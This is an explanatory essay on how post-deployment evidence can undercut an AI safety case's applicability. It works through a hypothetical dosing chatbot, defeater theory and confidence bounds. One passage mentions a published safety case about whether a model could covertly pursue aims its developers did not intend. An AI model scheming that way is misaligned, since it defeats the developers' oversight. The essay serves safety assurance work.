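# How deployment experience can undermine an AI safety case without refuting its argument

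## What a safety case claims and the conditions it depends on

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given operating context. Operating context means who uses the system, for what, in what surroundings and with which safeguards switched on. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and military aircraft, and since about 2024 developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have taken up the idea. The usual wording, safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", comes from a UK defence standard and is reproduced in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*.

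Those last words are a restriction. A good case for flying a drone over an empty test range gives no assurance about flying it over a town, but that doesn't make it a bad argument, because it was only about the range. With most systems, the difference between the use engineers argued about and how people actually use the system is harder to see. People often discover it only after release, through logs, complaints, audits or incidents. Such experience can undermine a safety case without refuting its argument.

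### Where safety cases came from

Older safety law mostly told operators what to build. In 1862, 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland after a pumping engine's beam snapped and sealed the pit's single shaft. Two years later Parliament required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) compares that law with regulations of 1984, which followed the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works and the 1976 toxic release at Seveso in Italy. The regulations required manufacturers who used certain dangerous substances to prepare a safety case demonstrating that they had identified the major hazards and had adequate controls. Cullen reasoned that a major accident often comes from several factors coinciding and is unlikely to repeat exactly, so operators have to look for hazards systematically.

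*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) says the nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Cullen, a judge, chaired the inquiry into Piper Alpha, the North Sea oil platform where an explosion and fires killed 167 people in 1988. On his recommendation, regulations in 1992 made certain offshore activities unlawful until the regulator had formally accepted a safety case for them. An operator who then departs from the procedures in its own safety case can be prosecuted. Similar rules followed for railways in 1994 and for high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

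Under this arrangement the regulator sets the goal and the operator, who knows the plant, argues that the goal has been met. How much the argument depends on the operating context varies by industry. Commercial aviation can rely on separate safety arguments from the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline. The Military Aviation Authority attributes this to the clearly defined, stable and well-understood context of all commercial flying. The context of military flying changes with each capability, so the Authority wants a single case that covers equipment, procedures and people.

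AI developers took up safety cases quickly. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), most later work builds on two early papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) added them to its release process, as "an assessable argument" that a governance body reviews before general availability. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires one when the company assesses the safeguards on a model that has reached a "critical capability level", at which the model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nothing is done.

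People are writing safety cases for frontier AI before the methods for doing so are fully developed. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write on behalf of the Institute that "full and correct" safety cases for frontier AI are not yet possible. Older industries have used safety cases for sixty years, but Habli and colleagues acknowledge that companies and regulators adopt them because the approach looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

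### Objectives, arguments, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts, including objectives, arguments and evidence. Objectives define what "safe enough" means. In the paper's sketch of a case for a large language model, the objective is to keep the probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. Arguments break the objective down into smaller claims that, if all true, imply the developer has met it. The sketch uses an inability argument, which is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it falls short of every dangerous capability on a list. Evidence is any observable fact that supports the smaller claims, such as test results, reports from outside experts who tried to break the system, or forecasts of how much better the model might get.

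A safety case's scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. Buhl and colleagues want it to specify the system and its intended deployment, including whether outsiders can download the model or only send it queries. They also want it to list which changes, such as fine-tuning after release or wider access, the case already allows for and which call for an updated case. The scope also includes other restrictions, such as a two-year time limit, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round it), or the exclusion of a use like medical diagnosis.

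For a frontier model, the scope tends to be very wide, since anyone with an account may ask it anything. The scope also changes over time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aircraft software stays fixed after certification, whereas developers keep fine-tuning and retraining AI systems and connecting them to new tools. An offshore operator can keep much of its operating context fixed through its own procedures, and it faces legal penalties if it fails to. A chatbot developer has some control over access and safeguards but very little over what people ask.

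One condition in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues limits how long the safety case holds. Tests before release measure the model as it is at the time. Afterwards, people will find better prompts and build better scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks), and the developer may train the model further. The sketch therefore includes buffers for one year of expected improvement from scaffolding and prompting, and for additional training that uses a little over 10% of the computation spent on the original training run. Once these buffers run out, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

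This condition can lapse without anything going wrong. The old test results remain accurate for the model that was tested, and the reasoning from them is as good as it was, but the results no longer cover the system people are using. The buffer covers a year of expected improvement, so if gains come faster than forecast, it will run out in less than a year, and the developer will know only if somebody is measuring. Google uses a comparable margin and says it may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the margin has become too small.

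### How a diagram records the conditions

Safety engineers often draw their arguments. The notation that matters most here is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s and which a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) now maintains. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six core elements. Three of them make up the argument proper:

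- A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. The top goal is the overall claim of the case.
- A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how a set of lower goals supports the goal above.
- A solution, drawn as a circle, is a reference to a piece of evidence.

Arrows with solid heads run down from the top goal through the strategies and lower goals to the solutions. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim in a loop would support itself. Each branching is an assertion that the goals below it, if true, are enough to establish the goal above.

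Arrows with hollow heads run from goals and strategies to the other three elements. A context gives information needed to interpret a claim or a reasoning step. Adelard, whose ASCE software handles such diagrams, gives the system's operational context as an example. An assumption, drawn as an oval marked A, is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. A justification, drawn as an oval marked J, gives a reason for choosing a particular claim or approach.

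According to SCSC, an author can assert that a claim is true only in a specified context, and a goal with an assumption attached is a claim about circumstances in which the assumption holds. An assumption attached to a strategy supports the step from the lower goals to the higher one. A justification applies only to the box it is attached to, but a context or assumption attached to a goal applies to the entire argument beneath it, so the author need not repeat it. This keeps diagrams readable, but in a large case an engineer may check every claim and test report in the lower half and never see the assumption, several pages up, on which all of them rely.

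This report calls an entry an *applicability condition* if it states something that must be true of the deployed system or its surroundings for the argument to apply to it at all. The term is not SCSC's, but the standard comes close to it. It calls for reusable argument patterns to include an "applicability" section stating the circumstances in which the pattern can apply, so that nobody uses it in a mismatched context. In the diagram of a particular case, applicability conditions appear among the contexts and assumptions, but not every context or assumption is one. A context may simply define a term. The standard's own example of an assumption, that the analysts have identified all credible hazards, concerns the quality of their analysis more than the world in which the system is deployed.

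A notation can include only the conditions that someone thought to write down. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the case for being unusually explicit about its argument, but they had more trouble with its conditions. They could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model together with its scaffolding, memory, tools and guardrails. The case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and runs Android, Search and Gmail. The case also relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and the reviewers noted that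 the developer would be working to increase some of them because they make a better product. They asked for the argument to include a description of the observed behaviour that would make the case invalid.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes describing the "system-in-context" at the outset by stating what lies inside the boundary that the case assures, what belongs to the environment, and what is out of scope. In its example, a company called RobotCorp uses an AI coding agent built on Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp assures the agent as it has configured it, but does not assure the things it relies on, which are the underlying agent as supplied, the internet, its own corporate functions and the law. Any of these could change while RobotCorp's argument stayed the same.

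Even a well-stated condition needs someone responsible for maintaining it. The Ministry of Defence's online guidance, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), tells project managers who accept a case with limits on use to consider how the limits will be communicated to the people who need to know and how they will be enforced. A contractor who wants to rely on a system's earlier record must demonstrate that the record applies to the updated version. Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the AI literature for neglecting this continuing work and treating the safety case as a defence of the decision to release, when in other industries it runs from early design to decommissioning. The criticism applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who call the safety case a living document and ask developers to track its claims after release, though they leave the procedure mostly unspecified.

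### The dosing chatbot

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicine doses. In its safety case, the company claims that fewer than 0.1% of the chatbot's answers are harmful. Its evidence is a test in which the chatbot answered 10,000 questions and gave no harmful answers. The company also assumes that about 1% of the questions people ask will concern children.

| Element | Entry in the dosing case |
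|---|---|
| Goal | The rate of harmful answers is below 0.1% |
| Context | The chatbot is in use for questions about medicine doses |
| Strategy | Argue from the chatbot's performance on test questions to its performance in use |
| Assumption, attached to the strategy | About 1% of questions in use concern children |
| Justification | The company's reason for choosing 0.1% as the limit |
| Solution | Results of the test: 10,000 questions, no harmful answer |

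We assume that the test was run honestly and the graders were competent, and we leave aside for now exactly how low a rate 10,000 clean answers can support.

The company releases the chatbot. Some time later, nobody has reported any harm, but an engineer reading the logs finds that 20% of the questions concern children.

The figure in the assumption box is wrong by a factor of twenty. As far as the logs show, the goal at the top may still be true, and the test results have not changed since release. A manager who wants to keep the service running can cite both facts and the absence of complaints, while a colleague who wants to suspend it can cite the false assumption. Safety engineers would call the log entry a potential defeater, which is a reason to withdraw belief in a claim that an argument had supported. But calling it that does not settle which of the two is right, how the entry affects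 the safety case, or exactly what the company has lost.

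## What it means for an argument to stop applying

The manager and the colleague agree on the dosing chatbot's test results and agree that the assumption is false, but they disagree about how the false assumption affects the company's safety claim. Philosophers had studied such disagreements for decades before safety engineers borrowed their vocabulary, because everyday arguments also depend on conditions that can fail.

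### Toulmin's exceptions and Pollock's red light

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin complained that formal logic oversimplifies how people reason. In formal logic, true premises either guarantee the conclusion or they don't. Outside mathematics they seldom do, but some arguments are still clearly better than others. Toulmin divided a practical argument into a claim and five other parts. His example was about the nationality of a man called Harry, and the dosing case can be divided the same way.

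| Part | Harry | Dosing chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | Fewer than 0.1% of answers are harmful |
| Data | He was born in Bermuda | 10,000 test questions, no harmful answer |
| Warrant, the rule that links data to claim | People born in Bermuda are British subjects | A chatbot does as well in use as it did on its test |
| Backing, the support for the warrant | The nationality laws | The statistics of random samples |
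| Qualifier | Presumably | Presumably |
| Conditions of rebuttal | Unless both his parents were aliens, or he has become a naturalised American | Unless the questions in use differ from those in the test |

Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, a summary from the UK's defence science laboratory, defines conditions of rebuttal as circumstances in which the warrant's general authority "would have to be set aside". A warrant can be set aside without being false. People born in Bermuda are still generally British, even if Harry is an exception. The word "presumably" allows for such exceptions. According to ICAR's *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, from a French research laboratory, it refers to specific things that could defeat the inference, rather than just expressing general caution.

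Toulmin grouped two kinds of exception together. If Harry gave up his nationality to become an American, he is not British. If both his parents were aliens, his birthplace no longer shows that he is British, but he may still be. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) point out in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* that he could have lived in the United Kingdom long enough to obtain citizenship.

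In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes rebutting defeaters from undercutting defeaters, terms he had introduced in the 1970s. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. Suppose an object looks red to you, which is normally a good reason to believe that it is red. Then you learn that it is lit by red lights, which can make things look red when they are not. The object's appearance is no longer a good reason to believe that it is red. But you have no reason to think it is some other colour, since red objects also look red in red light.

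Learning about the red lights matters only because red lights change how things look. Similarly, the share of children's questions matters only because the dosing chatbot can be reliable on adult doses and unreliable on children's. If it were equally reliable on both, the mix of questions would not affect the overall rate, and the mistaken assumption would be harmless. Pollock calls the statistical version of this a subproperty defeater. A high success rate in a large group is a reason to expect success in a particular case, until you learn that the case belongs to a subgroup with a different rate.

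### Three kinds of doubt about a safety case

Goodenough and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute applied these ideas to assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. They write each step of an argument in the form "if this evidence, then usually this claim, unless one of these exceptions holds". They also add a third kind of defeater to Pollock's two, the undermining defeater from Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments*. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence.

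Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* illustrates three ways to challenge an argument, using the example that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Learning that Tweety is a penguin rebuts the claim that Tweety can fly. Learning that Tweety is a bat undermines the evidence, although the claim is still true because bats can fly. Learning that Tweety is a chick of a species that flies undercuts the step from being a bird to flying, because Tweety is a bird but may or may not be able to fly yet.

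Their method, eliminative argumentation, is to list such doubts and rule them out, an idea they trace to Francis Bacon. In one example, the claim is that the key markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous, and part of the evidence is a set of logs in which no user made an error. They list six doubts and rule out four. They write the result as 4|6, which means only that two of the six doubts remain, and they insist that it is not a fraction. One remaining doubt is that the users in the logs were atypical, and the other is that the conditions of use were. Both correspond to applicability conditions, and nobody could settle either by checking the logs for errors more carefully.

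An engineer may also have to restore a doubt that was previously ruled out. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists this as one of the responses to contrary evidence. Based on an assumption, the dosing company had in effect ruled out the doubt that real questions might not resemble its test questions. After reading the logs, it has to restore that doubt.

Some safety engineers use "undercutting" more loosely than Pollock did. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), which proposes a stricter way of building assurance cases, applies the word to any evidence that is inadequate for the confidence required. That includes both irrelevant evidence and relevant evidence when there is too little of it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) likewise treat insufficient test coverage as a source of undercutting doubt. In Pollock's terms, a small test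 is only a weak reason, because nothing has broken its connection with the conclusion.

The difference matters because more testing of the same kind can make up for a small test but not for a broken connection. In Bloomfield and Rushby's own example, engineers have thoroughly checked a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a test result is correct. But they checked it against the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. To weigh this evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby use a formula from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, in which *e* is the evidence and *c* is the claim that the oracle is sound for the new version:

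weight = [P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For the changed requirements, good results on the old version are equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the weight is zero no matter how many checks are run against the old version.

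### When a condition turns out to be false

Most safety cases have roughly this form: if conditions C hold and evidence E is as stated, then the system is safe enough. The company can draw that conclusion only if the conditional is right and both C and E are true. In the dosing case, E is the clean test and C includes the assumption that about 1% of questions concern children. The log entry shows that C is false, so the company can no longer draw the conclusion from this argument.

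It doesn't follow that the chatbot is unsafe. Arguing "if C and E then safe, but not C, therefore not safe" is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) proposes rules for software that checks assurance cases, and these rules guard against the fallacy. Under them, each claim is true, false or unsupported, and when a lower claim is false, the claim above it becomes unsupported. Marking the upper claim false would be legitimate only if the lower claims were equivalent to it, and in most arguments they are only sufficient for it.

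An additional fact can turn an undercutting defeater into a rebutting one. Suppose the company learns that the chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of questions about children and to no others. If 1% of all questions were about children, as assumed, 0.01% of all answers would be harmful, which is well within the limit. But 20% of questions are about children, so 0.2% of answers are harmful, which is twice the limit. From the log entry alone, the company could conclude only that the test no longer supports the claim, but with the error rate as well, it can conclude that the claim is false.

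In classical logic, any "if ... then" statement with a false "if" part counts as true, so the company's conditional survives trivially. It also survives in a more useful sense, because the log entry gives no reason to doubt the company's basis for accepting it, which was that a test on a given mix of questions is a good guide to performance on that mix. If the share of children's questions fell back to 1%, the company could rely on the old test again.

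An "unsupported" top claim can be as bad as a "false" one, depending on what the company has to establish. Bloomfield and colleagues observe that if the top claim is "the system is safe", "unsupported" means somebody has more work to do. If the top claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", "unsupported" amounts to "false". An offshore operator is closer to the second case, because it may not operate without an accepted demonstration of safety.

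So the manager is right that nobody has shown the chatbot to be unsafe, but wrong to keep citing the test as evidence that it is safe in its present use, because, as the colleague says, the safety case does not cover the service people are using. Whether to suspend the service is a separate question. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) distinguishes what to believe from what to do when the evidence is evenly balanced. Someone who can't tell which of two picnic sites is better may as well pick one. A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has may do best to treat neither, if both are mild and the wrong treatment is dangerous. Both should accept that they don't know, but what they should do depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The decision about the chatbot is closer to the doctor's, since the chatbot advises parents on doses.

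### Sorting failures into four kinds

When experience after release casts doubt on a safety case, four questions help to identify what has gone wrong:

1. Is there direct evidence that the conclusion is false?
2. Is a statement about the system, or about the tests on it, untrue?
3. Is a statement about how, where or by whom people use the system untrue of the actual deployment?
4. If every statement in the case were true, would the conclusion still fail to follow?

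A "yes" to the third question means that an applicability condition has failed, and a "yes" to the fourth means that the reasoning was fallacious. Neither Pollock nor Goodenough and colleagues separate these problems, since both problems count as undercutting the step from evidence to claim. In the keypad example, the concern that usage conditions were atypical is about whether the evidence matches the world, but it has the same label as the concern that engineers had missed a relevant design error, which is about a gap in the reasoning.

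The dosing chatbot could fail in any of the four ways. Suppose pharmacists audit 50,000 real answers and find that 150, or 0.3%, are harmful. The conclusion is then false, whatever the test showed. If the argument was deductive, meaning that true premises would guarantee the conclusion, at least one premise or condition must also be false, and the company has to find it. If the argument only made the conclusion likely, the company may have done everything properly and been unlucky in its sample.

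Now suppose the audit never happened, but an engineer discovers that the grading software skipped 3,000 of the 10,000 test answers and recorded them as harmless. A premise about the test is then false, though the conclusion could still be true because the skipped answers may all have been harmless. In the original story, the grading was sound, but an applicability condition failed because 20% of real questions turned out to concern children.

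To illustrate a fallacy, suppose the share of children's questions in use is exactly 1%, as assumed, and the grading was sound, but the engineer finds no questions about children in the test set. The company never said there were any, so every statement in its safety case is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, call this an unrepresentative sample. It is one of 33 fallacies that they sort into eight groups, after comparing five general lists of fallacies and reviewing three real safety cases. Another is arguing from ignorance, or treating a lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. The manager commits this fallacy by citing the absence of complaints, unless the company has searched thoroughly for harm and found none.

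A reviewer with the safety case and the test set could have found the fallacy before release, but not the failed condition, which depended on what people asked afterward. Even so, fallacies are hard to spot in practice. When two researchers who helped write the taxonomy separately read an air traffic safety case, one marked 15 fallacies and the other 18, and only four were the same. They differed partly because one of them stopped marking an error that kept recurring.

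Greenwell and colleagues also claim that if an unanticipated event causes a failure, the safety case must have had a defect. That seems too strong, since the failure may happen in a use the case never covered, such as flying the test-range drone over a town.

### The bookkeeping objection

A sceptic can reply that a failed condition is just a false premise. If the argument includes "about 1% of questions concern children" as a premise, alongside "the chatbot answered 10,000 questions without harm", the log entry shows that one of the two premises is false, as the discovery about the grading software would. There is no logical reason to treat the condition (C) differently from the evidence (E), since "if C and E, then the system is safe" is equivalent to "if C, then if E, the system is safe". Whether the author lists C as a premise or a condition affects only how the argument is presented.

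Assurance 2.0 offers the sceptic some support. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of reasoning to be deductive wherever possible, so they close the gaps with extra claims, which they call side claims. They say that a side claim is logically just like the other supporting claims. Under the rules that Bloomfield and colleagues later proposed, a false claim of either kind leaves the claim above it unsupported.

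The usual way of calculating confidence also treats a doubt about how people will use a model the same as an equally large doubt about a test result. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a frontier model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. In a fragment of that argument with seven components, each component needed about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%. One method adds up the doubts, whatever they are about, so seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%.

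The sceptic can also point to a case that experts classify differently. Goodenough and colleagues list "the test results are not for the current system" as an undermining defeater, an attack on the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby classify their example, an oracle that engineers had checked against the previous version, as undercutting. Both examples involve good evidence about an old version. If the label depends on how the author happened to word the evidence, it may seem of little use.

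The sceptic is right about the logic, but the distinction is useful in practice because it shows the company which parts of its work it can reuse and which it must repair.

| Failure in the dosing case | What the company can reuse | What it must repair |
|---|---|---|
| False conclusion: audit finds 0.3% of answers harmful | The audit, as a record of where the chatbot goes wrong | The chatbot, or the service it offers |
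| False premise: software skipped 3,000 answers | The reasoning, and the 7,000 graded answers | The grading |
| Failed condition: 20% of questions concern children | The reasoning and the whole test, wherever about 1% of questions concern children | The match between the test and the use |
| Fallacy: no children's questions in the test | The test, as evidence about adult doses | The reasoning, and then the test |

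The company can repair a failed condition by changing the deployment until the condition is true again, but it can't repair a false premise this way. Goodenough lists restricting the claim as one response, for instance by not using the system under certain conditions. The dosing company could stop answering questions about children and refer parents to a pharmacist. It would then need evidence that its filter recognises those questions, but it wouldn't have to repeat the test on adult doses. Changing the service wouldn't show whether the 3,000 skipped answers were harmful, so somebody would have to grade them to find out.

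The kind of failure also suggests where else to look. If the grading software was faulty, every safety case that cites its results is in doubt, including those for other products. If the mix of questions has changed, the company should check its other claims about the same service, but not those about a service with different users. A fallacy may recur wherever the same team has used the same pattern of argument. The mix of questions also needs more regular monitoring than the test results, because it can change every week, whereas what happened in last year's test is fixed, even if people learn more about it.

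Asking how the argument could be repaired also resolves the disputed example of the old version. If a company tested version 1 and released version 2, it can go back to version 1 and use its test results unchanged. The failure is therefore like a failed condition, whatever experts call it. Going back would not repair the argument if an employee had invented the results for version 1.

An author can write every condition as a premise without losing anything, as long as readers can still tell which premises are conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby mark the difference by drawing side claims in a different position and colour from other claims, because side claims play a somewhat different role in the argument. In one of their examples, an expression such as *x*/*y* makes no sense if *y* is zero, so a claim that contains it needs a side claim that *y* is not zero. If the side claim is false, the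 rest of the calculation is still correct, but it doesn't apply to that value of *y*.

### Conditions nobody wrote down

The four questions work best when the conditions are written down, but no author can list them all. Goodenough and colleagues end their list of exceptions with an ellipsis to show that it is never complete. They compare the list to a hazard analysis, which is unlikely to identify every hazard because the environment may change or people may use the system in ways nobody imagined.

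Suppose a veterinary supplier links its website to the dosing chatbot, and soon a fifth of the questions are about dogs. Questions about children make up 1% of the total, as assumed, and the test results are accurate. No statement in the safety case is false, but the case doesn't cover how the service is now used. This looks like a fallacy under the fourth question, because every statement is true and the conclusion doesn't follow. It also looks like a failed condition, because the argument was good until the supplier added the link.

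Whether the missing condition was a gap from the start depends on the standard of reasoning. Under Assurance 2.0, a finished case should be so thorough that no credible new information would change the verdict, so the missing condition was a gap all along. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest marking an incomplete step with a claim that amounts to "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the gap. But if practical arguments always have unlisted exceptions, as Toulmin held, then the dogs are an exception that nobody had met.

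When repairing a safety case, it is more useful to ask whether a competent reviewer would have raised the point before release. A pharmacist shown a dosing test would probably ask about children, so leaving them out is a fault in the argument, of the kind Greenwell and colleagues call omission of key evidence. A reviewer who didn't think of a link from a veterinary website is less at fault. Hindsight makes this judgement difficult, since almost any condition looks obvious once it has failed. Lists of past doubts can give reviewers some help, such as the one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers can also ask about broad categories, as in the keypad example. The category "the users were atypical" includes dog owners, even if no reviewer has thought of them.

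Unwritten conditions also give developers an easy excuse. After any harmful answer, the company can say that its argument was sound and that the questioner fell outside a condition it had always had in mind. Two requirements limit this excuse. First, it must be possible to check the condition without knowing whether harm occurred, for example by counting questions about dogs without reading the answers. Second, the company must write the condition into the safety case from then on and accept the consequences, including that the case does not cover the service until dog owners stop using it or the company has tested the chatbot on their questions.

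### Conditions that protect a case from all evidence

An author can also write a condition so broadly that no experience could count against the safety case. Suppose the dosing company claims that its chatbot is safe "provided that people use it appropriately". When a parent gives a child the wrong dose on the chatbot's advice, the company replies that an appropriate user would have checked with a pharmacist. If the company counts every harmful use as inappropriate, its claim means only that the chatbot is safe when it does no harm. Greenwell and colleagues class this as circular reasoning, in which an author defines a key term so that the claim becomes trivially true.

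The formula for weighing evidence leads to the same conclusion. Using it requires estimating how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false. A claim that is true by definition cannot be false, so there is no such probability to estimate, and 10,000 clean answers support it no more than ten would. The assumption that 1% of questions concern children is better because an engineer could find it false in an afternoon.

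Some conditions are vague or hard to monitor but still meaningful. Greenwell and colleagues reviewed a safety case for storing radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay in Switzerland over ten million years. It assumes that people who might disturb the waste will have only present-day technology or "moderate developments thereof". The reviewers concede that it is hard to see how to avoid such an assumption, but add that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis moot. People could one day recognise that this condition had failed, although they might argue over what counts as moderate.

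A condition can also be clear and still exclude almost all actual use from the safety case. Suppose the dosing company's terms of use state that the chatbot is for general information and that nobody may rely on it to decide a dose. Anyone who checked the logs would find that this condition failed on the first day, because people ask a dosing chatbot about doses in order to decide how much to take.

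## What an operating record can show statistically

The dosing company's 10,000 clean answers don't prove that its chatbot never gives a harmful one. A chatbot that gave one harmful answer in a million would almost certainly have the same record. But the company can work out how high the rate of harmful answers could be before a clean record became unlikely, and whether that limit still holds now that a fifth of the questions concern children.

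### The 3/n rule

Suppose each answer has the same chance *q* of being harmful, regardless of the answers before it. The probability that *n* answers in a row are all harmless is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that a clean run leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is very close to −*q*, so

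*q* ≈ 3/*n*

For 10,000 clean answers, the bound is 0.03%, below the company's limit of 0.1%. Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were higher than 0.03%, a test of this size would come out clean less than one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 0.03% may differ from 95%, because it also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.6. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that engineers put the computer that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands. Supporting that claim with 99% confidence takes 4,600 tests without a failure.

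The rule rests on four assumptions:

- The trials are independent. If the 10,000 questions were really 1,000 questions, each reworded ten times, the test might be worth little more than 1,000 questions, and the bound would be nearer 0.3%.
- The system stays the same. After an update, the old answers count only if the company can argue that the update did no harm.
- The operational profile stays the same. This is the mix of inputs and situations the system meets, with the frequency of each.
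- Somebody would notice a failure. If the graders miss half of all harmful answers, 10,000 clean answers are worth only 5,000.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating history without checking the assumptions behind the statistics. They insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The operating records contain no such combination. A customer then installs the software somewhere that occasionally produces the combination, and the software fails each time this happens, although the inputs otherwise match the old records.

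### Recalculating for the real mix of questions

Sorting the questions people ask a chatbot into groups and calculating a bound for each is more workable than taking "identical" literally. People hardly ever ask exactly the same questions in the same proportions, so the literal reading would rule out statistics for any chatbot. The dosing company built its test to match the mix of questions it expected, so 100 of the 10,000 questions concerned children.

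| Questions | Clean test answers | Bound on harmful answers | Share in the test | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About children | 100 | 3% | 1% | 20% |
| All others | 9,900 | 0.03% | 99% | 80% |

Weighting the two bounds by the shares in use gives

0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 0.03% ≈ 0.62%

The test used to rule out harmful-answer rates above 0.03%. For the present service, it rules out only rates above 0.62%, which is about 21 times the original bound and six times the company's limit, so many unacceptable rates remain possible. Nobody has seen a harmful answer, and the true rate could still be zero. The log entry is an undercutting defeater, and the calculation measures how much support it has removed.

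Each bound has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Bishop and Povyakalo's method treats the groups jointly and keeps the confidence at 95%. It multiplies the original bound by the largest ratio of a group's frequency in use to its frequency in the test. For children's questions the ratio is 20, which gives a bound of 0.6%. This is slightly lower than 0.62% because a clean test would be extremely unlikely if both groups were at their limits at once.

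They also explain the result intuitively. The company keeps all 100 questions about children and discards others until the test has the same mix as the real service. That leaves 100 questions about children and 400 others, so the result is 3/500, or 0.6%. The 9,500 discarded clean answers no longer help.

The method works only if the groups are fine enough. Questions about a teenager's painkiller and a newborn's antibiotic both concern children, so if parents of newborns start using the service heavily, the bound for "children" may be wrong too. A group that the test left out has no bound. If a fifth of the questions concerned dogs and the test had included none, the company could not rule out an overall rate of 20%.

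The company can repair the argument with an audit. If pharmacists check 4,000 real answers about children and find no harm, the bound for that group falls to 3/4,000, or 0.075%, and the weighted bound for the service falls to about 0.04%. If the pharmacists would notice only half of harmful answers, the 4,000 answers count as 2,000, so the group's bound is 0.15% and the weighted bound is about 0.05%, still within the limit. But the limit applies to the average over all questions, and a parent may care more about the 0.15% bound for children.

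Extra tests before release would have taken less work. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example in which only 6 of 3,000 tests cover a rare kind of demand. If that kind made up 10.2% of demands in use instead of 0.2%, the bound would rise by a factor of 51. With 300 more tests of that kind, a shift of ten percentage points towards any kind of demand would little more than double the bound. By the same formula, 1,900 extra clean answers about children would have kept the dosing company's bound at 0.03% even if questions about children made up 20% of use.

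### Targets too strict to test

A limit of 0.1% is lenient by the standards of safety engineering, and 3,000 clean answers are enough to support it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as the one for civil aircraft, of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a system fails and then watches it run for *t*₀ hours without failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is

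*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the observer should give even odds on another 1,000. The observer would have to watch for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to give even odds on a billion failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that anyone who wants such assurance after a feasible test must have had most of it beforehand.

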